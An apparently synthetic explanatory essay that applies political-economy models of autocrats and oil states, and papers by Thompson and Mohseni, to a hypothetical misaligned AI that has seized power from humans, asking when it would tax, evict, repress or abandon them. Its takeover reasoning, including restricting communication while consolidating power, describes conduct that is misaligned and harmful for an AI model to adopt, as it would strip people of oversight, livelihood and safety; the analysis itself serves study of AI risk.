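# Would an AI Ruler Still Have a Stake in Human Productivity Once Machines Replace Human Work?

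## Why a ruler might protect the people it taxes

In political economy, a stationary bandit is a ruler who holds a territory securely and takes a regular share of what its people produce, instead of plundering them once and moving on. Economists use the model to explain why selfish rulers have so often kept order and protected their subjects, because dead or ruined subjects pay no taxes. Some have extended the model to artificial intelligence, suggesting that a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) might take power from humans and still gain more by taxing them than by destroying them. But governments that live on oil depend very little on their subjects' work, and many scholars think they treat their subjects worse as a result. An AI with enough robots could also depend very little on human work, which would give it less reason to protect people.

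### Roving and stationary bandits

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the American economist Mancur Olson asked why most large societies in history have had a government. He did not think their inhabitants could have agreed on one. In a society of a million people, anyone who tries to establish order does all the work and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone tries. Small bands of hunters can establish order by consent, but large populations left to themselves fall into anarchy, and roving bandits take whatever they find. People who expect to lose a harvest have little reason to plant one, so there is soon little to steal and the bandits are poor too.

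Olson thought of a solution while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Feng also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in his domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits, which seems odd because the bandits left after robbing them, while Feng stayed and kept taxing them.

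Self-interest alone can turn a bandit into a government if he is strong enough to keep every other thief out of a district. He no longer has to grab things before a rival does. If he takes only part of each harvest, and his victims trust him to stop there, they have a reason to grow more next year. Part of a large harvest can exceed the whole of a small one, so his restraint makes him richer. He now has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, because he collects payments from every victim. He also gains by letting people save, since they turn savings into tools and livestock and he can tax what those yield. He will even pay for public goods (things that benefit everyone in the territory, such as roads or flood defences) when they raise taxable output by enough.

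A ruler who collects a share of every increase in a territory's output gains when the territory gains. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest. Suppose the ruler takes a third. A road that costs him 100 coins and raises output by 600 brings him 200, so he builds it. If the road would raise output by only 240, he would collect 80 and lose money, so he doesn't build it, although he and his subjects together would have gained 140. He breaks even when output rises by 300, three times the cost. In general, the break-even increase is the cost divided by his share. The smaller the share, the less reason its holder has to consider the common good. By Olson's figures, a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's capacity to earn income, so it has reason to keep pressing for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains.

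A ruler can protect the people it taxes purely out of self-interest. Olson had read, in a book by Edward Banfield, about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. Olson agrees that a king has a reason to maintain the country. But the king is in the position of someone who owns all its wealth, including its people's labour, and he will charge a monopolist's price for the use of it. To maximize his revenue, he raises taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that his receipts fall. Olson compares him not to a wolf but to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because ranchers keep cattle for what they yield.

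Such a ruler also never has enough. Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes cost little compared with what autocrats spend in pursuit of military power, prestige and larger domains. The desire for more hurts subjects by pushing taxes up to the limit, but it also helps them because the ruler always has a use for one more person who produces a surplus.

As evidence, Olson gives a broad historical argument that most people from the empire of Akkad to the eve of the French Revolution were ruled by autocrats who lived off taxes, and that civilisation still advanced. This fits the theory but doesn't really test it, and he concedes in a note that many of the more remarkable advances came from places that were not dictatorships, such as Athens, the Roman Republic and the seventeenth-century Netherlands. He also calls the assumption of pure self-interest a caricature. Later writers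 have mostly adopted the reasoning, which Olson and Martin McGuire turned into a mathematical model in 1996.

### When protection stops paying

This reasoning applies only to a ruler who cares about the future. Economists measure this with patience, or the discount factor, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to income one period later compared with income now. For example, a mill might sell for 100 coins and pay 10 coins a year in tax. A ruler who thinks only about the coming year seizes it. For a ruler with a patience of 0.95, each year's tax counts for 0.95 times as much as the previous year's, so all the future tax is worth 10 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 190 coins, and he leaves the miller alone. At a patience of 0.8, the same tax is worth only 40 coins, so he seizes the mill. Leaving the miller alone is worth more to him than seizing the mill if his patience is above about 0.91.

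Olson says that rulers with short horizons have confiscated property, repudiated debts and debased coinages many times. A ruler with no reason to consider future output goes back to being a roving bandit. War can shorten a ruler's horizon, because a ruler who may lose a province next year has little reason to look after it. An uncertain succession can have the same effect, which is why Olson thinks that subjects who cried "long live the king" probably meant it.

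An autocrat's promises give his subjects only limited protection. He has good reason to promise never to seize the mill, since the miller will then invest in it. But no court can hold him to his word, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge or other power. His subjects are safe only as long as he concludes, year after year, that he gains more by taxing their property than by seizing it.

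Subjects must also produce more than they need to live on. Olson gives this condition only a few lines, but it matters more than patience for the case of AI. He writes that one hunter-gatherer tribe has little or no incentive to subjugate another or to keep slaves, because a captive produces too little above subsistence to make guarding him worthwhile. He cites a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves are virtually absent among the simplest societies and rather common among more advanced farming ones. People without a surplus therefore attract no stationary bandit. Foragers were safe from being conquered for their labour, but not from anyone stronger who wanted their land. Olson was writing about human rulers, so he did not need to consider a ruler with a better use for the land than keeping people on it.

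### Governments that live on rent

Olson simplifies his argument by assuming that the autocrat gets all his revenue from taxes. More than two decades earlier, the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy had described governments that plainly had other sources of revenue.

In economics, rent is income from owning or controlling something valuable, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to extract and sells for 70, the other 60 dollars are rent. That amount depends on where the oil lies and who controls it, and hardly at all on how hard anyone worked. In a 1970 paper on Iran, Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a country that regularly receives large rents from foreigners. Oil revenue was his main example, but he also counted what ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal and what companies pay to run pipelines across a country. As *The State in Oil Rentier Economies*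 (Abdulla, 1999) summarizes Mahdavy's concept, such income has very little to do with the productive effort of the society as a whole.

Mahdavy's idea became widely known through *The Rentier State*, a 1987 book from the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an Italian research institute. Giacomo Luciani and the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi edited it. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, described four features of such a state. Every economy contains some rent, but in a rentier state rent predominates, and how much is enough to count is a matter of judgment. The rent comes from outside the country. Only a few people generate it, while the rest distribute or spend it. The government is the main recipient.

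The requirement that the rent come from abroad matters most. A landlord class that lives on domestic rents needs tenants who can pay, so it would lose its income if it wrecked the economy they work in. Foreign buyers of oil, however, can sustain a country whose own people produce very little. For the same reason, Beblawi does not count a country that lives on foreign tourism as a rentier state if most of its people work to earn that income, even though the money comes, in a sense, from its climate and beaches.

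The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted his definition closely. Oil brought in more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their export earnings, but employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force. Such a government could lose much of its people's other output with little effect on its revenue. It could also stop taxing them. Anger at taxation without representation had helped to start democracies, and Beblawi argued that citizens who pay virtually no taxes demand far less say in politics. The budget becomes a list of planned spending. Luciani similarly distinguished production states, which depend on the domestic economy for their revenue, from allocation states, which receive money from abroad and distribute it.

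Beblawi, one of the theory's originators, expected such governments to give their people handouts rather than neglect them. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait had his government buy land from notable families at prices that bore hardly any relation to the market, to give them a stake in the new state. Within a decade or two, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were doing the same. Citizens who wanted a government job could usually get one, and tended to see their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Health care and schooling were free or very cheap, and public services were usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Beblawi saw harm in the fact that rewards no longer depended on work, which produced what he called a rentier mentality, and that citizens received as royal favours what taxpayers elsewhere could claim as their due.

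So an oil government can treat its people rather well for reasons unrelated to their output. Sheikh Abdullah was buying allegiance, which is worthwhile only for a ruler who has something to fear without it.

Even the prediction of political quiet has had mixed success. Kuwait's revenue made it look like a classic rentier state, which should have been becoming more autocratic, but the Carnegie Endowment (2008) observed that its politics did not fit that pattern. *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, an analysis of surveys in the Gulf monarchies, finds that many citizens show rentier attitudes in concrete choices about their own lives, but that their interest in politics is unusually high and goes together with considerable loyalty to their governments. Luciani himself later said that he had never meant external rent to be the only explanation of how oil countries work.

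The expectation that oil money makes rulers more repressive or careless of their people developed in research on the "resource curse", the disputed hypothesis that resource wealth worsens growth, democracy or the treatment of citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross noted that area specialists had often used oil to explain the lack of democracy in the rich Arab states, and asked whether the claim held more widely. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018), a review of the research since, notes that a handful of studies call the curse illusory.

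### An AI in the ruler's place

An AI ruler here means an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, that can take what humans produce and that humans can no longer overrule. This definition is close to Olson's account of autocratic power, except that the autocrat is not human. The argument about taxation applies only if such a ruler exists, which would already be a bad outcome for humans. Whether one could arise, and whether many systems would ever act as one, are separate disputes.

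An AI ruler might be more patient than any king because it need not age or worry about an heir, although a rival that threatened to displace it could make it less patient, as war does to kings. Its need for the surplus people produce seems less likely to last. While people still run its power stations and build its chips, it has reason to keep them alive and productive. Once machines can do that work, its income would not depend on its subjects, much like that of a ruler who lives on oil revenue.

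A ruler who owns an oil field and takes a third of the harvest still gains a third of any increase in the harvest, and has no obvious reason to refuse the money. This incentive may fail if people's output is worth less than the land, energy and goods needed to keep them alive and working, or if machines could make better use of the same land and energy. A king with oil wells rarely has to choose between supporting his subjects and using those resources for something more productive, but an AI ruler with enough robots might.

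## Models of a taxing ruler with income from elsewhere

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the story of the stationary bandit into a small mathematical model. Adding an oil field to the model alone doesn't change how the ruler treats his subjects. He neglects or harms them only if we add something else, such as a fear of revolt or a better use for the land they live on.

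### How the ruler sets taxes and spending

The ruler chooses a tax rate, t, and an amount, G, to spend on public goods. Public goods make people more productive, so spending raises their potential output, Y(G), which is what they would produce if nobody taxed them. A tax makes them work and invest less. They then produce only a fraction of their potential, r(t), and the fraction falls as the tax rises. The ruler takes the share t of what they actually produce, pays for the public goods and keeps the remainder:

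t · r(t) · Y(G) − G

He can choose the tax rate without knowing G. Like Olson's monopolist, he raises it until a further increase would reduce his receipts, which is where r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0. The first term is his gain from taking a larger share, and the second is his loss from lower output, since r′(t), the change in r per unit increase in the tax rate, is negative.

Then he decides how much to spend on public goods. An extra unit costs him 1 and raises actual output by r(t)·Y′(G), where Y′(G) is the gain in potential output. He collects only the share t of the increase, so he stops when one more unit raises actual output by 1/t, as in the earlier example of the road. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) derives the same stopping rule from a more general version of the model, in which the effects of taxes and public goods on output can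 depend on each other.

Two formulas, chosen for easy arithmetic, illustrate the model. The numbers that follow from them are not McGuire and Olson's results. Let r = 1 − t, so that people taxed at 30 percent produce 70 percent of their potential. Let Y = A·√G, where A is how productive people are, and the square root means that each unit of public goods adds less than the one before.

Revenue is then proportional to t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2. The ruler takes half of what people produce, and they produce half of what they could, so he collects a quarter of their potential output. His surplus, A·√G/4 − G, is largest when G = A²/64. If A is 80, he spends 100 on public goods. People could produce 800 but produce 400. He collects 200 and has 100 left after paying for the public goods.

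If people become half as productive, so that A is 40, the best tax rate is still one half, but the ruler cuts public spending from 100 to 25, and output falls from 400 to 100. If he had kept spending 100, output would have fallen only to 200, so the spending cut halves it again.

For comparison, McGuire and Olson considered an idealized democracy, which taxes people only to pay for public goods that benefit them. With the same two formulas, it would choose a tax rate of one quarter.

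| | Tax rate | Public spending | Output | Ruler's surplus | People keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxing ruler, A = 80 | 1/2 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Taxing ruler, A = 40 | 1/2 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Self-government, A = 80 | 1/4 | 225 | 900 | 0 | 675 |
| Self-government, A = 40 | 1/4 | 56 | 225 | 0 | 169 |

The prediction that the ruler spends less is less certain than the prediction that he taxes more. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, points out that the 1996 model ignores income effects, meaning that people may work more when a tax makes them poorer. When the model includes these effects, a selfish autocrat sometimes invests more than a benevolent ruler would, because his heavy taxation has shrunk the tax base and he spends to restore part of it.

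### Adding a fixed rent

If the ruler also has a fixed outside income, R, he maximizes R + t·r(t)·Y(G) − G. R doesn't depend on his tax rate or his spending, so it drops out of the conditions that determine the best level of each. With A at 80, he still taxes at one half and spends 100, whether R is 10 or 10 million.

The economist Daron Acemoglu gets the same result in a different model. In his MIT lecture slides, *Economic Policy under Nondemocratic Institutions* (Acemoglu 2026), an elite holds power, taxes a middle class of business owners and receives a natural resource rent. When the elite wants only revenue, it sets the tax rate that raises the most, and the formula for that rate does not include the rent.

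This is a difficulty for the theory of the rentier state, because not needing some income is not a reason to refuse it.

A rent weakens the ruler's reason to govern only if governing burdens him in some way other than money, such as effort or personal risk. Without that burden, he still prefers more coins to fewer and makes the same choices with or without the rent, even if he cares less about each extra coin as he grows richer. Suppose his satisfaction from income is the square root of that income, and the burden of governing lowers his satisfaction by 2 units. With no rent, taxation raises his income from 0 to 100 and his satisfaction from income from 0 to 10, so he governs. With a rent of 576, taxation raises his satisfaction from income only from 24 to 26, which just offsets the burden. He is then indifferent between governing and not governing, and with any larger rent he stops governing.

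That may describe an idle prince, but not Olson's ruler, who always wants more money for palaces and armies, and it might not describe an AI either. An AI that wanted as much computing power as it could get might value the last unit about as much as the first. It could also leave governing to copies of itself, and then compare the computing power they use directly with what it collects in taxes.

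Tax collectors and garrisons cost money too, and McGuire says that his analysis leaves such costs out. Suppose they come to 30 a year. The ruler's surplus from people with a productivity of 80 falls from 100 to 70, so he still gains from ruling them. But he would lose 5 a year on people with a productivity of 40, so he abandons them. This explains why a ruler might neglect unproductive people, but the rent again makes no difference, since a ruler without oil would abandon them too.

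People can be better off when the ruler abandons them. In the table, people with a productivity of 40 keep 50 under the ruler and 169 if they govern themselves. Neglect harms them in this model only if something else also goes wrong. They may fail to organize a government, as Olson expected of large populations, or the ruler may forbid them to have one or take the things they live on.

A ruler's neglect is worse when he keeps taxing people, because they can't easily make up for what he fails to provide. Azfar and McGuire imagine an autocrat who lets a province tax itself to add to his public goods. They prove that a local government acting purely in its citizens' interest would levy no such tax. In the example with A at 80, a province that adds 1 percentage point to the ruler's tax of one half raises about 4 coins for public goods. The extra goods raise output about as much as the extra tax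 reduces it, so output stays close to 400, and people's income after both taxes falls from 200 to about 196.

### When the ruler wants the land

So far the ruler's rent has come from a source like an oil field that takes up no farmland. The result changes if producing the rent requires the same land or energy that his subjects use. The calculation below extends McGuire and Olson's model and is not in their paper.

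Suppose people on a plot of land could produce 100 if nobody taxed them. At a tax of one half they produce 50, and the ruler collects 25. If machines on the same plot would yield 26 after costs, the ruler gains 1 by evicting the people. They lose their homes and the 25 they were keeping.

Machines can be less productive than the people and still replace them. A yield of 26 is about half of what people on the plot actually produce and about a quarter of what they could produce, but it is enough because the ruler compares it only with his own share. If he also has to spend 10 on public goods that only the people need, machines yielding 16 are enough. The decision resembles that of Olson's short-sighted ruler who seizes property, except that the ruler's patience wouldn't protect these people if the machines kept yielding 26 every year.

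The ruler gains from evicting people only if land or energy is scarce. If he had an equally good empty plot, he would put the machines there and keep collecting his 25. Real rulers may also collect less than the model's maximum, in which case less productive machines would make eviction profitable. *An Olsonian puzzle*, a blog post, tests a related prediction, that autocrats tax more heavily than democracies, and finds the opposite across 162 countries. It estimates that in a country of average wealth, a fully autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of GDP and a fully democratic one about 37.5 percent. Some of this gap may come from pensions and other transfers, which McGuire and Olson's idealized democracy doesn't pay. But autocrats evidently don't take half of everything. At a tax of one quarter, people on the plot would produce 75 and the ruler would collect about 19, so machines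 yielding 20 could replace them.

More thorough extraction has the opposite effect. The ruler collects only 25 from a plot that could produce 100 because his tax discourages work. If he demanded a fixed payment of 40 instead, people would have no reason to hold back, so they would produce 100 and keep 60. Both sides would do better than under the original tax, and machines would have to yield more than 40 to replace people. Economists call this fixed payment a lump-sum tax, and McGuire uses it only for comparison. In practice, the ruler would have to know what each person can pay, and people would have to trust him not to raise the payment after a good harvest. An AI ruler with detailed information about everyone might come closer than any king has to knowing what each person can pay.

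Slavery also raises the yield that machines must reach before the owner gains by evicting people. Suppose that forced workers produce 70 on the same plot, that their upkeep (the food, energy and goods that keep them alive and working) takes 20 and that guards take 10. The owner is left with 40, so machines yielding 26 no longer displace them. These workers are harder to replace than the taxpayers, though much worse off. Even so, no method of extraction can leave a ruler with more than people's full output minus their upkeep, which is 80 on this plot. Machines that yield more than 80 would displace taxpayers, tenants and slaves. Whether machines will reach that point depends on what human work will be worth compared with the workers' upkeep, which later sections discuss.

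In one case in Acemoglu's slides, the elite also runs businesses and competes with the middle class for workers instead of land. Taxing the middle class makes them hire fewer people, which keeps wages low and the elite's profits high. The elite would set the tax as high as possible for this reason alone, even if the state could collect no revenue. When it wants both revenue and cheap labour, it sets the tax above the rate that raises the most revenue. The tax rises with the number of producers in the elite, but the resource rent still has no effect on it. In this model, a ruling group that competes with its subjects for workers treats them worse than one that only owns an oil field. An AI ruler that ran its own factories would similarly compete with people for land and energy, though Acemoglu doesn't model that.

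### Fear of revolt

In all these examples the ruler is certain to stay in power. If his subjects might overthrow him, the rent does matter, because he would lose it with his power.

Suppose a ruler can permit or forbid newspapers and public meetings. If he forbids them, taxes bring him 100 and he has a 5 percent chance of being overthrown. If he permits them, people trade and work more effectively and taxes bring him 130, but the chance of overthrow rises to 15 percent. A ruler with no rent expects 95 if he forbids them and 110.5 if he permits them, so he permits them. A ruler with a rent of 500 expects 570 if he forbids them and 535.5 if he permits them, so he forbids them. With these invented numbers, the ruler forbids them once his rent exceeds 155.

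The political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) built a full model around this conflict in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Their ruler receives a fixed amount R, from sources such as oil or foreign aid, plus tax revenue that rises with the public goods he provides. Some of these goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and open government, also help people act together against him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods. In their model, the more of them the ruler provides, the more likely a rebellion is to succeed.

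He also has to satisfy a winning coalition, the supporters who keep him in office. In a directly elected presidential system this is roughly half the voters, and in a military junta it may be a few officers. A ruler with a small coalition can satisfy it with private payments instead of good public services.

Such a ruler can respond to a threat of revolution by providing more public goods, so that people have less to rebel about, or by restricting coordination goods, so that a rebellion is less likely to succeed. Restricting coordination goods damages the economy. A ruler who lives on taxes can hardly afford that, but one who lives on oil or aid loses little revenue and can compensate his few supporters with private payments. The drawback of providing more public goods is that a better-informed and better-organized public can demand more next time. The ruler may even choose to democratize,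 because a large coalition wants the same public goods as everyone else, so he no longer has to buy off two groups in different ways.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), tested part of this theory on data about how long national leaders stayed in office. Among leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with roughly half the risk of losing power, and the same amount of extra net oil exports with a risk about 20 percent lower. Neither had a discernible association with risk for leaders with large coalitions. This fits the theory, but when the analysis included oil and aid together, neither estimate was statistically significant. How long rulers stay in power is also only indirect evidence of how they treat people, and secure rulers may find it easier to build up non-tax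 revenue.

Acemoglu finds a similar effect when he assumes that the middle class is more likely to gain power as it grows richer. The elite then taxes the middle class more heavily than it would for revenue alone, partly to keep it poor. The tax rises with the resource rent because a larger rent makes holding power more valuable.

An AI ruler would behave this way only if people could still threaten it. While it was consolidating power, it might have good reason to restrict communication and keep people poorly organized. Once it had nothing to fear from them, it would lose this reason to repress them and any reason to buy their loyalty as Sheikh Abdullah did in Kuwait.

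### Paying for repression

*The Logic of Political Violence* (Besley and Persson, 2010) models when a government will use force to stay in power. The model has two groups of equal size, one in government and one in opposition. The government receives revenue R, spends G on public goods and divides the rest between the groups. Political institutions determine the opposition's share, θ, which runs from 0 to one half. The government can pay for an army out of its revenue, while the opposition must raise one from its own members' labour. Each unit of labour in either army costs the going wage, w.

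The outcome depends on Z = (R − G)/w, the money available to divide, measured in wages. When Z is low, neither side arms, because there is too little to fight over. Above a first threshold, the government arms and the opposition doesn't, which Besley and Persson call repression. Above a higher threshold, both sides arm and there is civil war. So a larger rent makes violence more likely, although it would change nothing for McGuire and Olson's secure ruler.

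Institutions can prevent this. The first threshold is

[(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) − γ] / m

where γ is the opposition's chance of taking power if nobody arms, and m is how much the government's first unit of armed force reduces that chance, per unit. To illustrate, let both γ and m equal one half. If the winner takes everything (θ = 0), repression begins when Z passes 1. If the opposition gets 40 percent, it begins only when Z passes 5. As the opposition's share approaches one half, the threshold rises without limit, because holding power no longer brings a larger share and neither side has a reason to pay for an army.

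In Besley and Persson's data for 1950 to 2005, countries with strong constraints on the executive were at peace in 93 percent of years, with repression in 3.7 percent and civil war in 2.8 percent. For other countries the figures were 77, 8 and 15 percent. The two groups differ in many other ways, so they also looked at events that changed governments' incomes or people's wages for reasons largely unrelated to local politics. These were seats on the UN Security Council during the Cold War, which tended to attract foreign aid, and natural disasters, which lower wages and also bring in aid. Both made political violence more likely, but only in countries with weak institutions, and most of the effect seemed to come through aid.

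This supports the idea that outside money encourages violence, but it is weaker evidence about repression in particular. The tests treat peace, repression and civil war as steps on one scale, and their measure of repression counts only purges, in which a government jails or kills its political opponents. The model also doesn't predict that repression becomes more common as outside money increases, because more money can turn peace into repression but also repression into civil war.

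In this model, higher wages make violence less likely because they make soldiers more expensive for both the government and the opposition. This differs from Olson's argument that rulers protect productive subjects, since the government's revenue here doesn't depend on wages. A ruler whose soldiers were machines wouldn't have to pay those wages, so its subjects' productivity would no longer make repression expensive.

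## Models of an AI that rules humans

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, replaced Olson's ruler with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own it. In the case closest to Olson's, humans can't punish the AI, escape it or turn to a rival, so they have no decisions to make. How they fare depends only on what the AI gains from each way of treating them.

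### Taxing or seizing

The AI could buy zinc at the market price, but it never does, because taxing people brings in more. It can either tax people, taking an amount T in every period and leaving them enough that they keep mining, or seize everything at once and get an amount S. After a seizure, people have little reason to mine, and perhaps no tools to mine with, so the AI gets only an amount s in each later period. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T, and T is larger than s.

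Let δ be the AI's patience. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to it now, and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the AI gives up today by not seizing, and the denominator is how far its income falls after a seizure. Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes if its patience is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At a patience of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190.

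Thompson expects an AI to pass this test easily. Unlike a human, an AI can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

However, a long-lived AI still has a reason to want zinc early if it can turn it into factories. Suppose that each unit it invests becomes 1.5 units a year later. A unit that arrives next year is then worth only two-thirds of a unit today, even to an AI that will last forever. In the example, that would make taxing and seizing equally good for the AI. Thompson's model does not include investment, and the effect would be weaker if human output, and the taxes on it, grew along with the factories. But a very fast-growing AI economy might still make its ruler behave as if it were impatient.

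Thompson thinks a sufficiently patient AI may even nurture people, because it gains from what they produce. He applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these raised the total it could extract, and would avoid torture that reduced output. He accurately calls this a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect anyone from cruelty that increased what the AI could extract.

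Thompson also thinks the AI might limit its own power, for example by capping its share, so that people trust it and invest more. Olson's objection to an autocrat's promises applies to this too, since nobody could enforce the cap. Some safety researchers have proposed giving AIs short-term goals, which would make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an AI that did gain power would have no reason to hold back from seizing everything.

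In Thompson's other cases, people do have choices. If several equally powerful AIs each control a territory, people can move some of their mining to a rival that takes less. The local AI then takes a little instead of seizing everything, provided it is patient enough by a condition of the same form as before. In the last case, which Thompson considers the bleakest, an AI has only one chance to take zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. It then pays them in advance to mine more if its patience over the short wait for the zinc is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring people and E is what it gets by trading with them. This works only if the AI can't force people to mine.

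### When robots can work the mines

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* presented Thompson's paper as a contribution to a literature. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He also assumes that after a seizure, income falls below what the tax would have brought in, which is reasonable while only people can work the mines. The calculation below, which is not in his paper, extends his model by letting robots run what the AI has seized.

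As before, S is 100 and T is 40. Robots raise s, the income in each period after a seizure.

| Income after a seizure (s) | Patience needed for taxing to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.94 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | no patience is enough |

Once s reaches 40, seizure gives the AI 100 immediately and then as much in every later period as the tax would have brought in. If s is above 40, seizure also brings in more than the tax in every later period. A patient AI gives those later gains more weight, which makes seizure more attractive, so the very long life that Thompson found reassuring would be a reason to seize.

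The change would also be sudden. An AI with a patience of 0.95 keeps taxing until s reaches about 37. Until then, people would not be able to tell from how they were treated how close the robots were to making them unnecessary.

As with the machines that replaced people on a plot of land, the robots only have to bring in as much as the ruler's share of what people produce. Automation may also lower that share by making human work worth less. If the tax brings in 30 instead of 40, the patience needed at an s of 10 rises from 0.67 to 0.78, and no amount of patience is enough once robots raise s to just 30.

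However, robots raise s only when they make seized property more useful to the AI. If the AI has its own zinc deposits, for example, robots working there earn the same whether or not it seizes the human mines, so their income, like the fixed rent from an oil field, does not affect the comparison. The result therefore depends on whether people hold something scarce.

Automation weakens the other two cases as well. An AI that can replace the miners loses less when people leave for a rival. An AI with better alternatives to trade gains more from ignoring people, so its I is higher. If trade is worth 20, the AI pays in advance at any patience above 0.5 when ignoring people is worth 10, but it needs a patience of 0.9 when ignoring them is worth 18.

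Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs. It would have little reason to steal, he says, but its other activities might still do great damage, such as pollution, as a side effect. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop, if defining and enforcing the terms didn't cost too much. They would be willing to pay more to prevent greater damage.

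This is the weakest part of Thompson's argument. Suppose that polluting saves the AI 5 and costs people 50. People could offer the AI 20 to stop, and both sides would gain. But if the AI has no use for anything people own, the 20 is worth nothing to it. If it does have a use for the 20, it can take the money and keep polluting. Paying in instalments might prevent such cheating, because the AI would lose later payments, but only if it still wants what people produce. And an AI that doesn't need human work might still want the land under a human city, a possibility that Thompson's description of a self-sufficient AI leaves out.

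### Bargaining with an AI that needs people less

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the AI's need for people as a variable. He also sets a higher standard than Thompson, who asks whether the AI leaves people enough to keep them producing. Mohseni asks whether they end up better off than they were before AI existed.

In his model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. Humans need some minimum share to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI is fully productive if they get it, but otherwise keeps only a fraction θ of its productivity, which measures its independence from humans. When θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without them, and when θ is 1, it is just as productive without them.

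For the people themselves, another important share of resources is the one that would leave them exactly as well off as before AI. That share is less than all the resources, because AI makes the ones people hold more productive. If AI makes them three times as productive, then in the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, people with a third of the resources are as well off as they were with all of them.

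He first considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all and that they have no power to damage. His theorem says that some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if, and only if,

θ < 1 − (the larger of the two shares)

If the AI takes everything and works alone, it gets a fraction θ of the maximum output. If it gives people a share x that keeps them working, it is left with 1 − x. So it never gives them more than 1 − θ, and people gain only if 1 − θ is more than the share that restores their old welfare.

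Suppose people need 5 percent of the resources to keep working and a third to be as well off as they were before AI. Both sides can then gain only if the AI's independence (θ), the share of its maximum output that it can produce alone, is below two-thirds. Let that maximum be 100. At an independence of 0.5, the AI produces 50 alone and 60 if it gives people 40 percent of the resources, so both sides gain. At 0.7, it produces 70 alone but only about 67 if it gives people a third, so it refuses.

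Making the AI ten times as capable changes none of this, because its output rises tenfold both with people and without them. Making people more productive does help. If AI made resources in human hands ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth of those resources to regain their old welfare, and both they and the AI could gain until independence reached 0.9.

At an independence of 0.7, the AI in the example still prefers to keep people working, because it produces 95 if it gives them only the 5 percent they need. It stops wanting their work only when independence passes 0.95. Between two-thirds and 0.95, it has reason to keep people alive and productive, as Thompson expects, but no reason to make them as well off as they were before AI.

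Even when the theorem's condition holds and both sides could gain, a strong bargainer might still leave people worse off. Mohseni assumes that if bargaining broke down, people would lose some fraction of their former welfare, through fighting or because the AI takes or outbids them for what they need. If they would lose half, an AI with all the bargaining power has to offer them only the other half, even if it couldn't produce anything without them. On his illustrative path, the AI gains bargaining power as it becomes more independent, and people fall below their old welfare when its independence is only about 0.34. The condition on θ alone would have allowed independence of about 0.67.

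Mohseni also computed results for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A division that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but the bargain left both sides better off in only 37 percent. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

People might also protect themselves by threatening to destroy some of the AI's output. If the AI is fully independent, the threat secures their old welfare only if they can destroy a larger fraction of its output than the share of resources they need, which in the example is a third. Suppose they can destroy 40 percent. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and their weapons don't improve, they can destroy only 4 percent, which is too little to secure them a third.

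### Promises, and people with something to withhold

People's bargaining position weakens as the AI becomes independent, so they might want to stop its development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can halt development and keep their current terms with the AI. If they let development continue, they must bargain again with a stronger and more independent AI. They halt it if they expect the new terms to be worse, even when continuing could have made both sides richer.

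If the AI could bind itself now to giving people a large enough share later, neither side would want to halt development that could benefit both. But the promise would have to hold even if the AI became able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that people should seek such commitments early, while they still have something to bargain with.

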